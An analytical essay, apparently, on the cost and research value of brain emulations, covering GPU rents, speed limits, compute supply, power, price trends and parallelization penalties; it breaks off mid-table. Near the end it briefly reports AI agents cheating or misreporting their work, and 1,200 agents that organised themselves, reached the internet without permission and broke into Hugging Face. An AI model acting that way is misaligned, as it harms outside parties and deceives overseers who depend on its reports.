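Two dollars an hour for an H100 was about right when 2026 began, but prices then rose. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on rental rates from a Russian technology site, cites the data firm Silicon Data for a price of just under $2 in January and close to $3 by August. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Nebius, which rents out AI processors, raised its H100 rate from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

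At $2.74 per processor-hour, djbinder's emulation costs $54,800 per clock hour, or about $11,000 per subjective hour at 5×. At Nebius's rate, it costs $90,000 per clock hour and $18,000 per subjective hour. Anyone renting 20,000 processors for a year would negotiate, so the $2.74 transaction price is the better guide. Owning the machines doesn't avoid the expense, because the owner gives up the rent they could have earned.

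GPU rents rose because AI became more useful. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40 percent rise in H100 rents in the spring and attributed it to demand for Anthropic's models, the popularity of open models, and AI companies spending newly raised money. The rent reflects what other customers would do with the processors, so it already includes part of the forgone value that a laboratory has to subtract when it runs a mind on them. If AI systems improve, running the same emulation gets more expensive.

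The price of memory may be rising faster than the price of arithmetic. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm a16z that show rents up 35 percent since January for the H100 chip and 160 percent for the H200. The H200 has essentially the same processor but 141 gigabytes of fast memory instead of 80. Two chips are weak evidence, but an emulation mostly needs memory, so a higher price for memory would raise its costs more than those of most other workloads.

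### How fast a mind could run

The $8,000 figure is based on a speed of 5×, which is low compared with what Hanson expected. In the *Scales* chapter of *The Age of Em*, he argues that because a brain works in parallel, the cost of an emulation should rise almost in proportion to its speed over a wide range. Doubling the speed would about double the cost per clock hour and leave the cost per subjective hour about the same. He calls the fastest speed at which this holds the "top cheap" speed, and he estimates it in two ways.

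One estimate of how fast an emulation could run uses the speed of signals. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, one million to 300 million times faster. Another estimate uses the time needed to compute a neuron's response. A real neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program could compute whether a neuron fires in 10,000 of those switching cycles, the emulation would run about a million times faster than a brain. Hanson adds that energy and cooling must be cheap enough to use such circuits.

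His signal estimate also assumes a computer the size of a brain, but 20,000 H100s fill a large hall. If signals have to cross 150 metres instead of 15 centimetres, the range falls a thousandfold, to between 1,000 and 300,000 times real time. That would still be extremely fast, but nobody knows how to compute a neuron's response in 10,000 cycles of the fastest circuits while fetching its thousands of connections from memory.

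djbinder starts from existing chips and reaches a limit of about 5×. The emulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and every processor has to finish one step and exchange results before the next begins. In real time a step lasts 100 microseconds, and at N times real time it lasts 100/N. Each of the 20,000 processors looks after 4.3 million neurons, and updating their voltages takes about 11 microseconds.

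- At 5×, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for synapses and messages.
- At 10×, it lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the neurons.
- At 100×, it lasts 1 microsecond, about the time a message takes to cross the network and return.

The communication limit may be too strict. Signals between distant parts of a brain take milliseconds to arrive, so machines simulating distant regions don't need to exchange spikes at every step. The Shenzhen simulation used these delays to send spikes early. If every signal between machines took at least one millisecond of brain time, the machines could exchange results once every ten steps, and network delay would matter only at about ten times the speed djbinder supposes.

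Moving data inside each processor is a harder problem, and it makes 5× real time look too optimistic. If neurons fire once a second, the computer has to read and rewrite every synapse's record about once per simulated second. In djbinder's central case those records fill 2 petabytes, so each simulated second requires moving 4 petabytes. Twenty thousand H100s can move at most 60 petabytes a second, but only 6 to 18 when the data are scattered, which limits the emulation to between 1.5× and 4.5× real time. If neurons fire three times a second, the range falls to between 0.5× and 1.5×.

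Schons also thinks that 20,000 GPUs running even the simplest human model would be slowed down because they would spend most of their time moving data. Zanichelli and colleagues rank the capacity of the links between machines, along with memory size, among the main hardware bottlenecks for emulating brains as large as a mammal's. The brain-scale simulation at Fudan ran at least 65 times slower than real time. Better software could close much of that gap, but 5× is closer to the maximum speed for such a fleet than to its likely speed.

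### Why a faster mind can be a cheaper one

Hanson's rule that speed doesn't change the price of a subjective hour fails for slow emulations, whose owners still pay for enough memory to hold every synapse. Once the mind is fast enough to keep the fleet busy, going faster takes more processors:

**processors needed = the larger of (processors to hold the memory) and (processors to keep up in real time × speed)**

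The central case needs about 20,000 H100s for memory and about 9,200 for arithmetic in real time. The second figure is also near the middle of the range needed for data movement if neurons fire once a second. The prices below assume $2 per processor-hour.

| Speed | Processors | One clock hour | One subjective hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1× | 20,000 | $40,000 | $400,000 |
| 0.5× | 20,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
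| 1× | 20,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 2× | 20,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| 5× | 46,000 | $92,000 | $18,400 |
| 10× | 92,000 | $184,000 | $18,400 |

Running faster adds no cost up to about 2.2×. Above that, Hanson's rule applies, and a subjective hour costs $18,400 at any speed until delays between machines become limiting. This is more than twice djbinder's $8,000, because the memo's timing accounts for the neurons and assumes that everything else will fit into the remaining 9 microseconds. At October's rents, a subjective hour would cost about $25,000.

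A laboratory that can't afford to run a mind around the clock should therefore run it at 2.2× for part of the day, save it, and rent the processors to someone else, rather than slow the mind down. Saving it would mean writing 80 gigabytes from each H100 to storage, which takes a minute or two at a gigabyte per second.

The saving disappears if memory becomes cheap compared with arithmetic. If a future chip held ten times as much memory, 2,000 chips could store the synapses. At nearly every speed, arithmetic would then determine how many chips were needed, and Hanson would be right. The same already applies to a mind that fits on one fully occupied processor.

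### A year of work, with and without sleep

At djbinder's figure of 5× human speed, an emulation that runs all 8,760 hours of a year costs about $350 million and thinks for 43,800 subjective hours. That is about 22 working years, at $16 million each. At 2.2× human speed on the same hardware, it supplies about 9.5 working years, at $37 million each.

Both figures assume that the emulation never rests. If it gets tired, pausing it won't help, because it will be exactly as tired when it resumes. Sleep's effects on memory and attention depend on neural activity, so the computer has to simulate sleep too. At 5× speed, eight hours of sleep take 96 minutes of real time and cost $64,000.

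Suppose she sleeps for a third of her subjective time and works for the rest. One clock year then yields 14.6 working years at $24 million each. If she instead takes evenings, weekends and holidays off, as most researchers do, she works about 2,000 hours in each subjective year. Five subjective years pass in one clock year, so the $350 million buys five working years at $70 million each. The cost of a working year therefore varies more than fourfold on the same hardware, depending on how much rest she is allowed.

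Shulman's method starts each task with a copy that was saved when rested, which would avoid most of this cost for work that takes less than a day. It doesn't help with a long project, because the copy has to remember what it learned on earlier days, and a brain probably needs sleep for that.

### Whose pay to compare it with

At October's rents, an hour of the emulation's thinking costs 55 to 270 times as much as an hour of djbinder's $200-an-hour professional, up from a range of 40 to 200 times. The comparison is fair for a good industrial chemist, but a laboratory with $350 million a year to spend on one mind would want to copy someone exceptional.

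The most sought-after AI researchers earn far more. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years, or about $31,000 an hour at 2,000 hours a year. An emulation of him at djbinder's $8,000 an hour would cost about a quarter as much, and one running in real time would cost about 30 percent more than employing him. In general, an emulation that runs at 5× and never rests costs less per hour of work than its original if the original earns more than $16 million a year. In real time, the threshold is $80 million.

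But such offers are poor evidence of what a copy would be worth. They consist largely of shares, and the employer is also paying to keep the person away from its rivals. They also depend on there being only one of him. The first copy might be worth tens of millions of dollars a year, but the fiftieth would be worth much less. And companies make these offers because they are racing to build better AI, and AI systems may be doing that kind of work themselves by the time anyone can emulate a brain. The comparison does show that djbinder's ratio varies with the pay of the person emulated. For a person who earns $2 million a year, or $1,000 an hour, it is 8 to 40.

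### How many minds the world's computers could hold

The memo estimates the number of possible emulations from a forecast of the world's AI hardware, 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Counts of actual hardware are now available. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing and AI, announced in January that the world total had passed 15 million (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million, of which about 16 million were running, assuming chips are in use three months after they are sold.

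Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, chip sales would have reached about 32 million by the middle of 2026, and those chips would have been running by about the end of September. At 20,000 chips per emulation, that is enough for 1,600 emulations. The same growth puts about 41 million chips in operation at the end of the year, which agrees well with the memo's forecast.

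If all 1,600 emulated minds ran at five times real time without rest, they would do the work of about 35,000 biological researchers. UNESCO counted nearly nine million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018, so these minds would add about 0.4 percent to the research workforce while using every AI processor on Earth. If each mind needed only one processor, the same machines could run 32 million minds in real time, which would do the work of about 140 million researchers.

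No one would get all the machines, and one percent of them would run 16 emulations. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so using all of them they could have run fewer than 200 emulations. Even the 36 safety researchers considered earlier would take 720,000 H100-equivalents, or more than 2 percent of the world's stock.

Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that capacity has grown an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth was slower in the latest year, and Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity grew at that rate, the number of emulations it could run would rise from 1,600 to 16,000 in two and a half years. Most of that growth comes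 from companies spending more on chips, so the number of emulations that could run would rise much faster than the price of running one would fall.

Emulations would also need high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted beside the processor, to store their synapses. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, explain that the supply of this memory limits how much AI hardware the industry can make. They estimate that two years of production could support tens to hundreds of millions of AI agents using today's most capable models.

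New chips are also improving faster for agents than for emulations. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the same Epoch research, describes an index of how many requests a chip can serve at once when AI agents work with long documents. By this measure, an Nvidia GB300 does eight times as much as an H200, although in a test with one large model its output was only about half of what was predicted. A GB300 has only about twice the H200's memory, so it holds only about twice as much of an emulated mind. A laboratory that uses new chips for emulations therefore gives up more AI work per mind than if it used old ones.

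### Power

A living brain runs on about 20 watts. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the hardware in Epoch's January count needs more than 10 gigawatts, or roughly 0.7 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, one emulation would draw about 13 megawatts, nearly 700,000 times as much as the brain it copies. If it ran at 5× real time on that power, it would use more than 130,000 times as much energy as the brain for each hour of thought.

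Electricity is nevertheless a small part of the cost. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 13 megawatts cost a little over $1,000 an hour, less than 3 percent of the $40,000 rent. But the electricity alone costs five times as much as the senior professional, so a real-time emulation can compete with an ordinary salary only if computers become more energy-efficient as well as cheaper.

Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a study of AI supercomputers that found their energy efficiency rising 1.34-fold a year. At that rate, computers would take about 46 years to match the brain's efficiency, but the electricity cost of an hour of emulated thought in real time would fall below $200 in only about six years.

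Energy is a much bigger obstacle to the speeds Hanson imagined. If running a mind in real time needs 9,200 H100s, running it a million times faster would take the equivalent of 9.2 billion. At present efficiency they would draw about 6 terawatts, nearly twice the world's average electricity generation. Hanson's condition about cheap energy therefore rules out his highest speeds until someone builds hardware thousands of times more efficient.

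### How long the price would take to fall

For an emulation to cost no more than the $200 professional, its price has to fall 40-fold if it runs at 5×, or 200-fold if it runs in real time. Heffernan cites Epoch's finding that the AI performance a dollar buys has risen about 49 percent a year since 2023. If that continues,

**years needed = ln(fall required) ÷ ln(1.49)**

which gives 9.3 years for a 40-fold fall and 13.3 years for a 200-fold one. The emulation would match the professional between about 2036 and 2040. That is several years earlier than if prices halved only every two and a half years, as in the battery example. Starting from October's $2.74 instead of $2 adds less than a year.

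The trend probably overstates the gains for emulations, because it measures the arithmetic that AI models use. Brain models use ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Heffernan also cites a study in which the speed of that arithmetic on Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.67 years, but the newest chips have improved mostly in other ways, and the Blackwell Ultra is little faster at it than the H100.

Memory matters more than arithmetic for an emulation. Judging by the growth from the Earth Simulator to El Capitan, memory takes about 1.7 times as long as arithmetic to improve by the same factor. If memory per dollar lags by the same proportion, the 40-fold fall takes about 16 years and the 200-fold fall about 22, moving the dates to 2042–2049. This adjustment is crude because it compares two machines rather than prices, but it better reflects what an emulation needs.

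Rents may also take a while to follow falling manufacturing costs. a16z found that the chips it tracked rented for 9 to 143 percent more than steady depreciation over six years would predict. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. If so, chip owners would keep the savings from cheaper manufacturing for some years before renters benefited.

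Schons's optimistic date for a first human emulation is the late 2040s. By 2048, the cost of a clock hour in real time would fall from $40,000 to about $9 on the 49 percent trend, or to about $285 on the slower trend for memory. Extending a trend for two decades is unreliable, but neither figure is far above a professional's hourly pay. If very capable AI helped to build an emulation by 2033, prices would not yet have fallen that far. Even on the faster trend, an hour of its thought would cost 3 to 17 times as much as an hour of the professional's.

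## Whether more and faster minds yield proportionally more research

If the price falls and a field that employed a thousand chemists can afford the equivalent of a hundred thousand, discoveries would probably come less than a hundred times as fast. Many of the added chemists would repeat one another's work, and others would have to wait for unfinished results. The size of this loss matters as much as the price, because a laboratory pays the same amount to run each additional copy, however little that copy adds to the research.

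### An equation for ideas

Economists usually estimate the effect of extra researchers with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use it in this form:

**growth rate of knowledge = constant × researchers^λ × knowledge^(−β)**

"Knowledge" stands for something measurable, such as crop yields or the number of transistors on a chip, and its growth rate is a percentage per year. The exponent λ, called the parallelization penalty, measures how much faster research goes when more people work at once. With a hundred times as many researchers, knowledge grows a hundred times as fast if λ is 1, but only ten times as fast if λ is 0.5. The exponent β measures how quickly discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. If β is 1, the growth rate that the same team can achieve halves each time knowledge doubles.

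Under the equation, the total progress of a constant-size team depends only on researchers^λ × years. Sandberg's doubt about whether 10,000 people working for one year could match 1,000 working for ten is therefore a doubt about λ. If λ is 0.5, the larger team does only 3.2 years of the smaller team's work in its one year. The value of β affects how much progress that work produces, but not how much work the larger team does.

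λ also supplies a term that the earlier sum left open, the value of one more researcher. For a small addition to a field, that value is simply λ. If λ is 0.5, even the first emulated chemist contributes half as much as the average chemist already there, because part of what she does makes someone else's work redundant. For large additions the average value is lower still. The table applies this to the example of 4,000 battery researchers whose funders rent computers for emulations.

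| Year the software arrives | Size of the field, compared with before | Pace at λ = 1 | Pace at λ = 0.75 | Pace at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 1.06× | 1.06× | 1.05× | 1.03× |
| 2050 | 2× | 2× | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| 2060 | 17× | 17× | 8.4× | 4.1× |

In the bottom right corner, each of the 64,000 researcher-equivalents adds on average a fifth of what a battery researcher contributed before. If the software arrives late, research still jumps, but by much less than the increase in head count.

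### Estimates from past research

The best-known evidence is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that research effort was rising substantially across industries, products and firms while research productivity fell sharply. By the time of the study, doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

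Some people dispute this measure of research productivity. An OECD account of the debate traces the disagreement to the assumption that researchers should sustain a constant percentage improvement. By that standard, a team that adds one bushel per acre to corn yields every year appears less productive each year, though it is doing as well as ever.

For the economy as a whole, Trammell and Korinek take from Bloom and colleagues a ratio λ/β of about 1/3. This ratio determines how much a permanent increase in researchers eventually raises the level of knowledge. With a hundred times as many researchers, knowledge ends up 100^(1/3), or about 4.6, times as high as it would otherwise have been. But the ratio alone doesn't determine how quickly knowledge rises. λ = 1 with β = 3 fits the estimate, and so does λ = 0.5 with β = 1.5. If knowledge was growing by 1 percent a year when the researchers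 arrived, then after ten years it would have risen by 214 percent in the first case and by 84 percent in the second. Trammell and Korinek point out that Bloom and colleagues cannot tell from their data whether both exponents are high or both are low.

The ratio also varies widely between fields. For chips, Trammell and Korinek get about 5, because the workforce grew only a fifth as fast as the chips improved. Their figure comes from the same research that shows chip ideas getting harder to find. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) finds 0.825 for computer chess, where the data are best. Its 90 percent intervals for other fields are very wide, at 0.8 to 2.4 for computer vision and 0.2 to 3.1 for linear programming, a standard method of finding the best use of limited resources. It also says that dividing one growth rate by another, the method behind the chip figure, probably overstates the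 returns in chess by a lot.

Values for λ alone are harder to find, and some are modellers' assumptions. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists older studies, several of which counted patents. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation could affect the economy, assumes about 0.4 for money spent on software research, though one of its calculations uses 0.14. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for technology in general. The highest figure comes from Ho and Whitfill's study of three areas of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages that study's results.

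| Source | λ | Pace with 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Older studies, lowest to highest | 0.1 to 0.85 | 1.6× to 50× |
| *GATE* | 0.4 | 6× |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 0.75 | 32× |
| Ho and Whitfill, averaged | 1.4 | 630× |

A λ of 1.4 would mean that each researcher becomes more productive as more are added. That may happen in a tiny field, but here the figure is more likely a measurement error. Chan and colleagues note that computing power grew along with the workforce, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from computing. Ho and Whitfill also had to estimate the workforce from the number of people publishing papers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a better measure of effort, which averages the growth in human researchers, computing for experiments and computing for AI workers, each weighted by what laboratories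 spend on it. Laboratories would have to release much more detailed accounts before anyone could calculate it well.

For emulated chemists, a λ between 0.4 and 0.75 seems a reasonable guess. A hundredfold increase in researchers would then speed up their field by roughly 6 to 32 times. This range is wide, but even at the top of it, a million copies would produce less than a million times the research of one chemist.

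### What is different about copies

All these estimates are based on biological researchers, who differ from one another and take decades to train. Using copies of one person would change the result in several ways, some of which would help research.

*Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) explains why large fields lose efficiency with a model in which researchers can make an advance only when they know the latest one, and otherwise spend their time catching up. In a larger community, the frontier moves faster and more of the members are behind it at any moment. Among N researchers, only about √N are at the frontier, or about 100 in a field of 10,000. If each of them is equally likely to make the next advance, the pace of research rises with the square root of the number of researchers, so λ is 0.5.

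Emulations could skip some of the catching up. One emulated chemist could spend a month reading everything about an electrolyte, and her operators could then make a thousand copies of her, all of whom would remember it. But once the copies have worked apart for a few months, each knows something the others don't, and they have to read one another's reports. Replacing them all with fresh copies of whichever chemist made the latest discovery would have the same drawback as Shulman's restarts.

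Copies would also think alike, as Hanson feared. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, makes the point about copies of an AI model: a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Statistics gives an idea of how quickly the benefit of extra copies runs out. When n equally accurate judges each make an estimate, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, their average is as good as that of

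**n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)**

independent judges. If ρ is only 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent people, and no number of copies is worth more. This applies to judgements that every copy makes, such as which of several battery designs deserves ten years of work. It matters much less when the copies divide up a list of compounds to test.

Trammell expects AI teams eventually to be more varied than human ones, because engineers can alter an artificial network much more easily than a brain. Emulated teams would still need more scans to become more varied.

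Copying can also raise the average quality of a field. As more of the population has gone into research, the average ability of researchers has fallen, according to work by Ekerdt and Wu that Trammell and Korinek cite. Without that decline, they estimate, λ/β would be about 3/5 instead of 1/3. A field that grows by copying its best people avoids the decline, so a hundredfold increase in researchers would eventually multiply knowledge by about 16 instead of 4.6. This gain should survive the loss of variety if the laboratory copies thirty excellent chemists rather than one.

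AI systems would have two further advantages that emulations would mostly lack. Trammell and Korinek suggest that λ could be higher for machines because an extra processor can make an AI system larger, whereas human research grows only by adding separate brains that communicate slowly. They also cite the idea that discoveries get harder partly because a brain can't consider many existing ideas together, which a large AI model might be able to do. An emulation would still have one person's working memory and would still have to communicate with colleagues in words.

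### Faster instead of more

Running fewer emulations at higher speed avoids the parallelization penalty, because twenty chemists who all think five times as fast still each have only nineteen colleagues to keep up with.

They would still have to wait for their experiments, such as a battery test that takes three months. Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster, gives the effect on a whole project:

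**speed-up = 1 ÷ (share spent waiting + share spent thinking ÷ speed of thought)**

If half of a project's time is spent waiting, thinking at 5× makes the project 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1) = 1.67 times as fast. Infinitely fast thinking would only double its speed. The table includes 2.2×, the speed that 20,000 H100s could reach in the last section's calculation without more processors.

| Share of the project spent thinking | At 2.2× real time | At 5× real time | With infinitely fast thought |
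|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2.2× | 5× | no limit |
| 90% | 2.0× | 3.6× | 10× |
| 50% | 1.4× | 1.7× | 2× |
| 20% | 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.25× |

If λ is 0.5, five times as many researchers working in real time would make research 2.2 times as fast. Running the original team at five times the speed would be faster still only if thinking takes up more than about 69 percent of the project's time. If λ is 0.75, the threshold is about 88 percent. Thinking probably takes up more than 88 percent of the time in mathematics and theoretical physics, and probably less than 69 percent in battery chemistry.

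Gwern's essay *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* explores the extreme version of this. In the chamber, which comes from the anime series *Dragon Ball Z*, two people live through a year while a day passes outside. Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for it. The people inside can't send an email or order a part, and if a laptop fails they may lose the year. If they make a mistake in the second week, nobody is there to point it out. They also age, so a scientist who went in to earn a dozen doctorates would spend her best years in what amounts to a prison. They can't run a clinical trial, because the patients are outside. The best customers Gwern can think of are hedge funds and software companies, for whom a year's lead over a rival might be worth millions of dollars.

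Gwern then argues that people who doubt the value of fast emulations imagine them facing the chamber's drawbacks, most of which wouldn't apply. An emulation can stay in contact with the world, though slowly. At 365×, a web page that loads in one second seems to take six minutes, which is irritating but far better than waiting a year. It doesn't have to bring its own food and power, and its body doesn't age, though its mind may still lose the ability to learn, as Hanson worries, which would limit how many doctorates it could use.

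An emulation's most useful advantage is that it can work on other projects while it waits. Suppose a project takes a chemist 100 days, half spent thinking and half waiting. An emulation of her running at 5× would finish in 60 days and be busy for only ten of them, so it could rotate among six such projects, while she could manage two. Each project would finish only 1.67 times as fast, but the emulation would complete five times as many per year.

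Amdahl's law limits how soon a particular answer arrives more than it limits how much research gets done. In a field with many separate questions, fast emulations could increase output almost in proportion to their speed, provided the laboratory has equipment for all the experiments and, where those run on computers, enough machines left after running the emulations. For one urgent question whose steps depend on each other, the time spent waiting for experiments limits how soon the answer arrives.

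Gwern also uses Amdahl's law to argue for a continuing role for fast general minds. If a person directs specialised AI tools that become faster every year, the person's share of the total time grows towards 100 percent. Laboratories would then have a strong reason to replace the person with a faster mind. That could be an emulation, but it could equally be an AI system that can direct the tools.

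### A ceiling on parallel work

Jones's equation sets no upper limit on how much adding researchers can speed up a field. With λ at 0.5, a million times as many researchers would make it go a thousand times as fast. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks the lack of a limit is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually several times over.

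He proposes that the research effort a field can use is either the effort available or the effort its "parallelization technology" can absorb, whichever is smaller. This technology includes whatever lets people divide work, do it at the same time and combine the results. A good simulator of the factory would increase the effort the field can absorb, because engineers could test many changes at once. The tools Anthropic has built for coordinating teams of AI agents also increase it. If a field's current methods can absorb only ten times its present workforce, a hundred emulations per current worker would add no more research than ten.

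*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a more gradual version, which it credits to Trammell. A growing workforce first splits up the work that is easiest to divide, so each new researcher gets tasks that are harder to separate from everyone else's. Eventually extra people can contribute almost nothing, and progress depends on experiments that must be done in sequence. In the equation, λ falls as the field grows. Estimates from ordinary growth would then be too optimistic for a hundredfold increase, even if they are right for a doubling. Chan and colleagues similarly warn that economists have tested the equation only against growth of a few percent a year.

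Whether the ceiling matters in the long run depends on how fast it rises. Trammell distinguishes three outcomes for a field whose discoveries also enlarge its workforce, as they would if AI systems did AI research:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the workforce grows, progress is as fast as the ordinary equation predicts.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the field's technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, only later.
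- If it improves just fast enough for steady growth, the extra minds raise the growth rate but don't make it keep rising.

Nobody knows which case applies, and Trammell says researchers have barely studied the question. He also expects automation to bring a large one-time improvement in coordination, since new AI workers can start with all the information their predecessors were using. Emulated workers would get some of that improvement, but they would still have to read the information first.

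Technology in the leading economies has improved at a roughly constant rate for over a century, while the number of researchers has grown greatly. Bloom and colleagues explain this by ideas getting harder to find. Trammell and Korinek describe a more pessimistic explanation that fits the same facts, in which ideas are no harder to find but extra researchers add almost nothing, perhaps because experiments have to happen in sequence. For an owner of emulations, more copies would help under the first explanation but would be nearly worthless under the second, where only faster thinking or faster experiments could raise the pace of research.

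The extreme version of diminishing returns to research is probably wrong. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), a Stanford working paper on why growing populations haven't produced accelerating growth, calls severely diminishing returns "empirically questionable". It would also be odd if having a tenth as many researchers made no difference. But the first tenfold increase in researchers could bring moderate gains, and later increases very small ones.

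### What happened when AI laboratories added digital workers

AI laboratories have recently started doing something similar to hiring emulations, by adding very large numbers of cheap digital workers to research teams that used to have a few thousand people at most.

AI's share of the work has grown quickly. According to Anthropic's own measurements, reported by Chan and colleagues, AI systems wrote a few percent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. By the same measurements, the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. OpenAI and Google also report using AI in nearly all of their technical work.

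OpenAI has enough computing to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and AI agents use roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. That amounts to 20 million researcher-days of work per day, though Chan and colleagues think this could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate assumes agents that match human experts, and current ones don't. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days, and agents sometimes cheat or misreport what they have done, so people have to check them. If the agents did match experts, and OpenAI had begun with 2,000 researchers, even a λ of 0.5 would have made its research 100 times as fast, and nothing close to that has happened.

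Amdahl's law explains how agents could write most of the code without making research many times faster. If writing code used to take up 30 percent of a researcher's week and agents now do 80 percent of it instantly, the researcher saves 24 percent of the week and works 1.3 times as fast. If the 26 percent of Anthropic's work that AI now completes used to take up 26 percent of its researchers' time, they would now work at most 1.35 times as fast. These calculations leave out useful work that agents may do that nobody would have attempted before. Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains have not yet reached the level at which AI progress would start to accelerate by itself, though newer systems are probably getting close.

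An incident in July 2026 bears on whether copies can coordinate. OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of hacking tests to complete separately, but the agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Digital workers can evidently organise themselves in large numbers without a manager. The episode is poor evidence that a thousand copies would divide up a research programme sensibly, though, because nobody had asked for the work the agents organised.

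Whether each of these limitations applies to emulations depends on its cause. Agents contribute less than you would expect from their number mostly because their abilities are uneven. A good emulation of an experienced chemist would have all her abilities, including those that people now have to supply when they check an agent's work, such as noticing that a result looks wrong. Its quality would be closer to 1, and each copy should contribute much more early on than an agent. An emulation would also be a person with her own plans. A brilliant emulated chemist might well want to leave a laboratory and found a competitor, which Trammell expects AI models not to do.

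The losses that come from numbers should carry over better, because any large group of workers can duplicate effort or queue for the same experiment. Trammell suggests measuring these losses by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time, such as making a small language model train faster, and recording where extra agents stop helping. This would be the first controlled estimate of λ for digital minds. The estimate might be too low for emulations of thirty different chemists, who would think less alike than copies of one AI model. It might also be too high, because AI agents can take in one another's logs almost instantly, while a chemist emulated at 5× speed needs 12 minutes to read a report that takes the original an hour.

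## Whether computers are better spent on thinkers or on experiments

A battery test needs a bench and a technician, so running an emulated chemist doesn't take resources away from it. But machine-learning researchers test ideas by training models on the same kind of processors that an emulated researcher would need. Each processor used to run an emulated mind therefore reduces the laboratory's research compute, the machines it uses for experiments.

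How much this matters depends on whether a field is held back more by a lack of thought or a lack of experiments. Two people argued about this in 2017. François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, wrote in an essay that "our brains themselves were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". He thought that people solve problems mostly with tools and knowledge outside their heads, so improving only the brain would, in his view, be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting more goods.

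In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined emulated AI researchers who think 1,000 times as fast as before and can use computers, but can't run new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that AI would then advance perhaps 50 times as fast, because the researchers would choose smaller experiments that finished sooner, while giving ordinary researchers computers 1,000 times as fast would probably speed up progress by a factor of 5 at most. Windows on Theory (2017), a computer science blog, agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone seldom explains why some people changed history, but still expected that simulating more people at higher speed would lead to faster discoveries.

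Yudkowsky's guesses imply that a 1 percent increase in the speed of thought is worth more than twice as much as a 1 percent increase in computing (50 is 1,000^0.57, and 5 is 1,000^0.23). But in his example the faster minds need no extra computing, while a real laboratory would have to give up experiments to run them.

A laboratory could avoid paying to run idle minds. When an emulated researcher starts an experiment and has nothing else to do, her operators could save her state, run the experiment on her processors, and restart her when the results arrive. They could also keep several saved researchers and run whichever one had the most useful thinking to do. They would still have to decide how to divide processor-hours between thinking and experiments.

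### A break-even rule

A standard formula from economics makes it possible to compare the two uses:

**output = L^α × K^(1−α)**

L is the number of researchers, K is the number of processors that run experiments, and α measures how much the work depends on thinking. If α is 0.41, then 1 percent more researchers raise output by 0.41 percent, and 1 percent more processors raise it by 0.59 percent.

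Suppose an emulation occupies c processors and does the work of m researchers. Starting it increases the number of researchers by a fraction m/L and reduces research compute by a fraction c/K. Output goes up if α × m/L is larger than (1−α) × c/K, or equivalently if

**c/m < [α/(1−α)] × K/L**

The left side is the number of processors the laboratory gives up for each researcher-equivalent it gains, and the right side is the most it should give up.

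A laboratory with 1,000 researchers and a million processors has a K/L of 1,000. If α is 0.41, it should give up at most 695 processors per researcher-equivalent. The table shows what happens when the laboratory starts its first emulation.

| How the emulation runs | m | Processors per mind | Processors given up per researcher-equivalent | Change in output |
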